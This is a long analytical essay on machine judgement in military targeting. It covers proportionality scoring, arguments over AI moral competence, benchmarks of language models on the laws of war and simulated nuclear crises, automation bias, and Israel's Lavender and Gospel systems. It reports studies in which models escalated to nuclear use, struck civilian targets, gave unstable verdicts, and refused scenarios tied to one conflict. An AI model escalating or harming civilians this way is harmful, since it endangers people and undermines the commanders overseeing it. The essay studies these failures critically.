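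The law also does not require the option with the best score. If r is 80, the bomb scores 62 and the small munition 61, so a machine that maximised the score would drop the bomb and kill 11 more people for a gain of one point. A commander who did that would have trouble explaining why the small munition was not a feasible precaution. If r is 5, the lorry scores best, but the law probably still permits the small munition.

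A program could follow the law's structure more closely. It could exclude unlawful targets, then attacks that would cause excessive harm, and then any option with a feasible, less harmful alternative that offers a similar military advantage. But its programmers would have to make up three numerical limits instead of one, for "excessive", "feasible" and "similar".

### Should commanders state r?

A defender of the calculation can reply that people already apply an r without stating it. A commander who chooses the small munition over the lorry treats destroying the workshop as worth at least 9.3 deaths. Leaving the number unstated makes it harder to notice when officers contradict each other.

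Such contradictions can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose two commanders face identical workshops, and one drops the large bomb while the other attacks the lorry. Between them they can expect to stop 1.45 workshops and kill 14.2 civilians. If both used the small munition, they could expect to stop 1.6 workshops and kill six civilians. Each commander might defend her own choice, but together they do worse on both counts than two commanders who shared an r of 20.

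The cut-off values come closest to a real trial of stated numbers, although they limited deaths regardless of the chance of success. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that they forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. Deptula objected that a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

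Gersten's account gives less reason to hope that a numerical limit will make people deliberate, because by his account there was no need for discussion below the limit and little discussion above it. He said that commanders wanted a limit after a military lawyer stopped an attack on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in 2001 because nobody could prove that four people around him were fighters. With an agreed limit of six, an officer who counted four could go ahead and tell the lawyers to stand down. Later, each time Gersten telephoned his superior because he needed to exceed a limit, the superior told him to do as he saw fit.

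An r fixed at headquarters could fail in the same way. It would also go out of date, since the workshop is worth less once the garrison has left. An enemy who discovered r would know how many civilians to keep nearby. These are good reasons not to let a machine fire whenever the score is positive, but software could still show a commander what her choice implies. It could display the break-even values, 9.3 and 73.3, without choosing between them. A commander about to approve the large bomb would then see that it scores best only if destroying the workshop is worth more than 73 civilian lives, and could ask herself whether she believes that.

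## Can a machine make moral judgements about an attack?

Software can show a commander that the large bomb scores best only if destroying the workshop is worth more than 73 civilian lives. Whether it is worth that many is a moral question, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer it if asked. Suppose the commander's staff give a model the whole file on the workshop and it recommends the small munition. Someone who calls that recommendation a moral judgement may mean any of three things.

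| Claim | What it means for the workshop | Arguments that concern it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: the machine's verdicts match those of good judges | Conscientious officers would also choose the small munition | Nobody can write moral judgement down as rules; models score well or badly on written cases |
| Competence: it responds to the reasons that make a verdict right | It recommends the small munition because three deaths are fewer than 14, and would change its advice if the facts changed | A machine without feelings can't grasp what a death is; it only imitates moral talk |
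| Agency: it is a moral agent that people can hold to its verdicts | The families of the three dead could demand an answer from it, and blaming it would make sense | A machine has no commitments of its own, and punishing it is pointless |

Research on language models distinguishes performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from competence, which is producing them for good reasons. A pupil who copies from a clever neighbour performs well without competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that ethics tests typically measure only whether a model's outputs are acceptable. Competence is also different from legal responsibility. A six-year-old may refuse to hit her brother for the good reason that it would hurt him, but no court would hold her responsible if she did hit him. The argument that killing must be done for the right reasons is about competence, so it would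 still apply even if a machine's verdicts were perfect.

### Can rules capture moral judgement?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had another argument in 2015, and this one is about performance. It draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody could turn what a good person knows into a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the rules, a case would turn up in which applying them mechanically would strike that same person as wrong. Applied to weapons, the argument runs:

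1. Deciding well whether to attack takes moral judgement.
2. No list of rules lets someone without moral judgement reach the right answer in every case.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. A machine therefore cannot match a person of good judgement.

The girl who scouted for the enemy with her two goats shows why the second premise is plausible. The rule "Never fire on small children" is right in her case. But another child might be carrying a bomb into a crowded market, so an engineer adds an exception for children who are about to kill many people. The engineer must then define "about to", and decide what the weapon should do if adults forced the child to carry the bomb and the crowd still has time to run.

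Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that good judgement takes some further ability, such as seeing a fact as morally important or adjusting one's principles and verdicts until they fit each other. Enemark similarly says that sensors can detect a man's rifle but cannot judge who he is or why he has it. Enemark adds that breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a soldier disobeys a bad order.

The argument works well against programs like Arkin's ethical governor, which apply rules that people wrote. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them towards the answers that people prefer, and the model needs no written rule about children with bombs. If McDowell is right, people learn morality through upbringing, from examples and correction rather than from a list, until they can see what a new case calls for. Training a language model looks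 more like this kind of upbringing than like writing a program.

A defender of the argument can reply that a trained model still follows rules, because a computer runs it by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. The third premise is true in that sense. But the second premise is about rules that somebody could write down and an outsider could apply, and it gives no reason to think that no computation could match a good judge. The argument works only if "rule" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both plausible. Its conclusion is also less damaging than it sounds, since a machine that sometimes gets a moral question wrong may still be right more often than a tired officer.

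A system that learns from examples picks up whatever separates them, which may differ from what matters morally. If all the children in its training pictures are small, it may learn to spare small people and fire on a tall boy of thirteen. Somebody also has to label each example with the right verdict, and conscientious officers would disagree about whether to use the small munition or attack the lorry. Training on the majority's answers would teach the machine what most officers think, which could be wrong.

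### Can something without feelings grasp what a death is?

A calculator can compare 14 with three, but nobody would say it understands what a death is. The commander knows what it is to lose somebody, dreads being wrong and will one day die herself. A language model has been trained on more descriptions of grief than any person could read, but there is no good evidence that it has ever felt grief.

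Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and suggests that machines may not fully inherit the taboo on nuclear weapons if it rests partly on such feelings. Tong Zhao, a scholar at Princeton University, thinks the problem may go beyond missing emotions, because models may not understand "stakes" as people do (quoted in Common Dreams, *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, 2026).

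Functionalists reply that what makes something a belief, a fear or an understanding is its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On this view, understanding death means treating it as permanent, expecting the family to grieve, seeing that no payment makes up for it, and taking all of this into account when deciding. A system that reliably did so would understand death well enough to weigh it. People often judge well about things they have never felt. For example, people born unable to feel pain can still know that it is cruel to burn someone.

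Critics can answer that such people have other feelings to build on, whereas a sociopath may describe grief perfectly without caring about it. The functionalist can say that the sociopath fails the test too, because other people's deaths stop counting in his decisions once nobody is watching. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. If moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

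The functionalist reply is a good answer to the claim that no machine could ever grasp what it weighs, but it doesn't show that any existing machine does. It also implies a demanding test, which is that a model that really gives weight to deaths should give them the same weight when somebody rewords the case, translates it or asks twice.

### Artificial moral agents

Some philosophers think a machine can be a moral agent without understanding death. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without step-by-step instructions, adapts, and can do moral good or harm. They accept that such a program isn't responsible in the way a person is, but think we can still censure it by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it.

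Correcting or disconnecting a program does not show that it is a moral agent, because engineers do the same to faulty lifts. Holding an officer to her verdict involves more, because the families can ask for her reasons, she has to apply the same standard to the next block of flats, and she can come to see that she was wrong. Deleting a program may protect future victims, but it does not give the families reasons for the attack. Enemark advises the British government not to characterise AI as an artificial moral agent. This is sensible, because the label suggests that somebody other than the commander made the decision.

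### Written cases about the law of war

The fullest test of language models on IHL is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models had to recommend a course of action when, for example, the enemy used human shields or a military target stood beside a protected building. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers.

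Claude Opus 4.6 did best, making lawful recommendations in 92 per cent of the places where a legal constraint applied. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85. Three large models that anyone can download and run scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three small ones that fit on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The best models made subtler mistakes, some of them about proportionality. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across all nine models, accounting for 38 per cent of the total.

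A model with a score as high as 92 per cent would still break 80 out of 1,000 such constraints. The marking is also open to doubt, because the three models that marked the answers were among the nine tested. The checklists rely on precedents and define in advance what counts as disproportionate. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with three experts about fairly settled law, but not that it would choose well between the small munition and the lorry, where no precedent gives the answer.

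Models can also drift from the law over a long exercise. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air wars with three older models. In each, six copies of one model played rival nations for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, including strikes on military targets, on targets with both military and civilian uses, and on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one nation struck a civilian target in about two thirds of the wars with Llama 3.1, a third with GPT-4o and a sixth with Gemini 2.5. For strikes on civilian and mixed targets, average expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

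Drinkall's casualty figures are rough averages from past strikes, and the civilian list includes a commercial airport, which can become a military objective in a war. But avoiding hospitals and refugee camps doesn't require subtle moral judgement when the list labels them as such.

### The same case in different words

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise most tests of moral judgement for using tidy cases, with the important facts already highlighted, and for marking only the verdict. They marked five abilities separately, including identifying the morally relevant facts and recognising when information is missing. On tidy cases, the six models they tested generally did better than ordinary people. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people.

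Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to language models and to Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. Such a model might answer "no" when a commander asked whether to go ahead with a strike, and "no" again when she asked whether to cancel it.

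Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured stability on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model's five answers all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made nuclear choices significantly more common for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, a result that gave *Don't Want Your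 LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) its title.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the test itself. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model pick at random among its likelier answers. People are inconsistent too, and nobody has yet given these scenarios to human experts for comparison. Changing the country can also justify different advice, since some states threaten early nuclear use and others promise never to strike first. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though only 1.9 per cent of the time.

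Even so, a model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next does not give deaths the consistent weight a functionalist would look for. Because its verdict changes between runs, people also have no single verdict to hold it to.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple war games, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from complete surrender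 to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in the field, were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of these resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the third deliberately.

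GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game that had a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. In the multiple-choice test by Jensen and colleagues, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. A long game gives a model many more chances to use them than a single question does, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the multiple-choice answers alone would have given a very misleading idea of what GPT-5.2 would do in a crisis with a deadline.

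Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, warn against treating such games as evidence about human leaders. Their explanation for the escalation is mundane. They argue that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons but discuss their doubts in private, and few authors explain how to accept defeat.

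If that is right, the models were reproducing a literature rather than responding to what a nuclear war would do to people. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. For example, GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as limited to military targets and away from population centres. Payne thinks its training had left it with real constraints on what it would do. But governments often describe their own strikes in much the same words, so GPT-5.2 may have copied the phrasing. Its stated reasons can't show which explanation is right, and researchers have made little progress in checking such reasons. *Position* (2026) cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, who found that existing tests of models' justifications do not examine whether the reasoning supports the decision.

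| Test | Models | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Simulated air wars of 14 turns |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Nuclear crisis games |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama 3.2-3B | Written scenarios |
| Jensen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, ERNIE 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B | Multiple-choice questions |

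No published test of this kind appears to cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They may well do better on written cases, since the large models far outscored the small ones. It is unknown whether they would be steadier in a long crisis.

### From written cases to combat

Much of the judging happens before anyone writes a case down. Someone has to establish that the ground floor is a workshop and that three residents are likely to die, and leave out most of what the sensors recorded. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, expects armies to hand this work too to agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Such an agent might compare a drone's video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy", decide which source to trust and send another sensor to look. In January 2026 the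 US Department of Defense announced plans for agents to support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

A model that judged every clearly described case correctly could still recommend a terrible attack if another model had misdescribed the scene, and the enemy will try to cause such mistakes. Li and colleagues report that their models' performance fell steeply when they removed information from the scenarios, and some information is nearly always missing in combat.

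The tests are also too small to show that serious errors are rare. If a model got all 136 scenarios right, it could still be wrong in about 2 per cent of similar cases. To be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, testers would need to see it judge about 3,000 varied cases without a mistake.

A better test would give models and experienced officers the same raw material, such as video, radio transcripts and out-of-date records, and have a panel mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Testers could then change one fact at a time. Moving the strike to an hour when the families are at home should change the recommendation, but renaming the town should not. A model that passed thousands of such comparisons, while another team tried to fool it, would have a reasonable claim to competence, at least by the functionalist's standard. An army could also run the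 model alongside real operations for a year without showing anyone its advice, then compare that advice with what people decided and what happened. No army appears to have published a trial like this.

### An adviser that only objects

An army can let a model raise objections to an attack without first settling whether the model understands death. Suppose the model reads every plan for an attack and may only point out problems, such as a school holiday that will keep children at home or a public map that shows a clinic next door. Nobody may treat a lack of objections as approval. Staff can check each objection, so a good one is useful even if the model produced it by imitating lawyers.

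The model's objections could be useful even if most of them were wrong. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 planned attacks contain a serious error that nobody has noticed. The model catches 14 of them and wrongly objects to 98 of the other plans, so only one objection in eight is right. If each objection takes half an hour to check, the staff spend 56 hours and stop 14 attacks that should not go ahead. That is well worth the time for attacks planned days in advance, but half an hour may be too long when a rocket launcher appears on the edge of a town.

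The experiments suggest where such an adviser would fail. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned 90 per cent of the legal constraints that applied in the scenarios by Li and colleagues, but the small models that a unit could run without a connection to a data centre mentioned less than a third. The three commercial models refused to answer any scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one set in the former Soviet Union, so an adviser might refuse to answer in one war but not in another. Several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones, and a real plan is likely to contain hundreds of irrelevant facts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models lean towards inaction, and such a model may neglect the harm of not attacking, including the deaths of the soldiers whom the workshop's drones would kill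 next week.

Staff who disliked an objection from the model could reword the plan until the objection no longer appeared. To prevent this, an army could keep every version of the plan with the objections to it, and run each plan through the model several times in different words. If the answers differed, someone would have reason to look at the plan more closely.

A human officer who objects to an attack may damage her career, which gives her commander a reason to take her seriously. Objecting carries no risk for the model, and a commander who tires of its objections can switch it off. Unlike the model, the officer can also refuse to take part if her commander overrules her. Enemark notes that disobeying orders for the sake of a greater good has sometimes taken moral courage.

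## How well do people weigh an attack, with and without a machine's advice?

Armies cannot count on having an officer brave enough to refuse a bad order. People who want machines to make some decisions to attack often cite a survey of American troops in Iraq as evidence of how badly soldiers behave, while those who want humans to keep making them tend to mention a Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer in 1983. In practice, software often recommends a target and a person approves it, so how people treat a machine's advice also matters.

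### What American troops in Iraq reported

In August and September 2006, military mental health specialists surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq anonymously, asking about ethics for the first time. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property needlessly. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and more than a third of the troops would allow torture to save a comrade. Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops had not acted on such thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who reported mistreatment or needless damage.

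In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues from this survey that robots need not be perfect to behave better than soldiers. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically, and violations were also more common among those who had lost a team member. A robot need not feel anger or grief, and one working alongside soldiers could report those who break the rules.

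Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017) replies that, by the same figures, about 90 per cent of the troops reported no such mistreatment during one of the deadliest periods for American ground forces in decades, and 83 per cent did not agree that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. This fairly corrects the idea that most soldiers are brutes, but 10 per cent of a brigade of 3,500 is still 350 armed people, which is a worrying number.

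A bigger problem for Arkin is that the survey has little to do with choosing targets. Mistreatment meant stealing from non-combatants, hitting or kicking them, or damaging property unnecessarily. The commander considering the drone workshop is away from the fighting and has a staff, a lawyer and usually some time. She is more likely to go wrong because a record is out of date than because she is angry. The survey is better evidence about patrols, checkpoints and house searches. A robot's lack of anger would help most in that work, but machines are least ready for it because they would have to recognise surrender and tell a farmer from a fighter.

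Two of the survey's questions, both on the rules of engagement, came closest to decisions about force. Eleven per cent of soldiers said that members of their unit modified the rules to accomplish the mission, and 6 per cent said that members ignored them (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*). The answers do not show what those soldiers did, or whether anyone died.

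Warner and colleagues also tested whether training could improve soldiers' conduct. Officers in one brigade in Iraq led small groups of their own soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers surveyed said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily. Three months after it, 5.0 per cent of a different sample of 421 said so. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

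The study had no untrained comparison group, so less intense fighting could explain the results, as could soldiers becoming less willing to admit misconduct after hearing their officers condemn it. Still, the training was an hour and a half of films, which costs much less than a robot. Comparisons between machines and soldiers should use soldiers who have had this training.

### Petrov's five missiles

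Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated an American missile launch, and soon four more. His superiors might have had only minutes to decide on a nuclear response. Petrov had to tell them whether the warning was real, and he said it was a false alarm.

Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. He was right, although he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

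Petrov had good reason to doubt even a fairly reliable system, because nuclear attacks are far rarer than lorries carrying drone parts. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the satellites detect every real attack but raise a false alarm one night in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real.

Petrov's decision took only minutes, but it was deliberation. He had evidence that did not come from the satellites, he knew what an attack ought to look like, and he could choose not to report the warning as genuine. But we tell the story because he was right, and officers also disbelieve machines that are working properly.

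In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The crew expected an attack and thought they saw one. Arkin uses the case to illustrate "scenario fulfilment", in which frightened people fit new information into what they already believe.

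Petrov's case can be used to argue for keeping people involved, and the Vincennes case for replacing them. We need experiments to find out how often people are right to overrule a machine, because we can't learn that from either case.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst commits an error of commission if she approves a school as a target because the software flagged it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a clinic because no warning appeared on her screen.

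In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. The gauges showed everything the students needed, but those with the aid had largely stopped looking at them.

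A more accurate machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly a sensible response, because checking accurate advice is usually a waste of time. An officer who reviews ten recommendations a day from software that errs once in 1,000 will encounter a mistake about every 100 days. She would need unusual patience to check every recommendation carefully enough to catch it.

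The best-known military cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

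The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties during the main fighting, but only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. The Patriot crew was therefore in much the same position as Petrov, but with less time, less independent evidence and an apparent threat to their own lives.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* concludes that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology itself. The Tornado case supports this only in part. The crew trusted the machine too much, but they had been trained to trust it, and its classifier was built in a way that confused a Tornado with a missile.

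### Sharkey's five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist who criticised Arkin's ethical governor, uses research on people's automatic reasoning to grade human control of weapons on five levels. These levels are more informative than saying a person is "in" or "on" the loop.

| Level | Division of work | In the workshop case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The commander studies the evidence and decides whether to attack |
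| 2 | Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses | She chooses between the workshop, the lorry and a fuel depot |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The software proposes the workshop and waits for her answer |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | The munition launches in 20 seconds unless she stops it |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | She learns about the attack afterwards |

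Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and thinks level 2 may be acceptable if the person really deliberates. He worries about level 3 because of automation bias and rejects levels 4 and 5.

At level 4 a person can still stop every attack, but Sharkey rejects it. The first reason is that people who must answer in seconds fall back on fast, automatic reasoning. They suppress doubt, invent causes to fill gaps, favour what they already believe and fail to notice what evidence is missing, such as a recent picture of a target building.

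His other reason is that a veto reverses the legal default, which is to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. At level 4, an attack on a doubtful target goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. Suppose the operator is distracted while software proposes ten targets. At level 3 those ten attacks do not happen, but at level 4 they all go ahead, including any she would have stopped.

Both reasons are persuasive for attacks on people and buildings. They are much weaker for Phalanx, the gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, because hesitating could kill the crew and few civilian objects look like an incoming missile. Sharkey's levels should also include a condition about the work done before the commander chooses. A commander at level 2 who picks from a bad list may know less about her target than one at level 3 who has an hour to check a single proposal.

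### Testing cadets

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on military automation bias in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from what was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

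Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, seemingly because they knew enough to be impressed but not enough to be careful. The effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, in return for a few bonus points in a required course. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

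| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, among all the easier AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, only where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures have 95 per cent confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. On these estimates, if each group received 1,000 pieces of wrong advice, about 83 would mislead a cadet and about 182 would mislead a member of the public. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

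Switching to the adviser's answer may also have been sensible rather than biased. In a task with two possible answers, a practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to a tested adviser's. The difference between the groups remains after statistical adjustment for practice scores. But one short practice round is a rough measure of how sure people felt, and AI became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys.

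Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures are probably weak evidence of aversion, because they appear to include people who were right from the start and so had nothing to change. The number of trials suggests this, since it is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice counted. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission, since nobody had to notice a threat that the adviser had missed.

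It is unclear whether cadets would do as well in an operations centre. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an army would field only software that is usually right, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become complacent when software is usually accurate. No cadet had a superior demanding more targets or had been awake for 20 hours. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and officers later in their careers. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a related survey experiment that put people in a situation like Petrov's with an AI to advise them. It reports signs of automation bias there too, although the participants were only playing a game.

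### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about people who approve a machine's targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely individual men in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was a man.

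The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army therefore accepts that Lavender exists, but disputes the reports of what it did and how carefully people checked it. Officials have not confirmed any of the reported figures.

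The army has been more open about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In 2023 it said publicly that the system helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a targeting system had generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, while the army had previously found about 50 a year. These figures show how much faster the army could find targets, but they don't measure how well anybody checked them.

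Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by the *Washington Post*, think the report that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the decisions reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the operators were following a policy, and automation bias does not explain their decisions. The danger to the people on the list would remain, however, since a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate accepts it for thousands of people at once.

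If the allegations were true, the list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people who should not be on it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to review the list, and he would come to a wrongly marked person every three minutes and 20 seconds on average. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a militant.

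Nobody has shown that the army attacked everyone on the list, so it may not have attacked all 3,700 people who were wrongly included. If it had attacked 1,000 people chosen at random from the list, about 100 would have been the wrong targets, not counting anybody who lived with them. A strike on the wrong man brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family.

Longer reviews would have been feasible. At half an hour per name, 100 analysts could have finished the 18,500 hours of work in under five weeks. If such a review removed 60 per cent of the wrong names and 5 per cent of the right ones, the analysts would approve 855 right names and 40 wrong ones out of every 1,000, and the error rate would fall from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. Someone would still have to check, just before each attack, that the man was where the army thought he was. But if reviews really took 20 seconds,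 that was mostly because of how many people the army chose to assign to them.

### The strikes on Iran in 2026

Before 2026, American units had used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of over 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also cite Bloomberg's reporting that US Central Command used Maven in the war against Iran to give senior commanders information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days.

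*How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap*, an opinion piece in The Diplomatic Insight, reports that the American operation had 5,500 targets in eleven days. It reports that Admiral Cooper, the American commander, said humans make the final decision. It also claims, without giving evidence, that people had seconds to override a recommendation.

The pace alone does not show how long anyone deliberated. Attacking 5,500 targets in eleven days means 500 a day, or one roughly every three minutes. Ten teams each working eight hours a day would have just under ten minutes per target, while a hundred teams would have just over an hour and a half. Staff may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. To judge the admiral's assurance, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many they rejected.

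The most important figure is how many of the software's recommendations the reviewers rejected. Rejecting one in 20, for good reasons, would show that they were adding something. If they rejected none out of 5,500, either the software was better than any known system or they were not really reviewing. An army could publish its rejection rate without revealing anything useful about a particular target.

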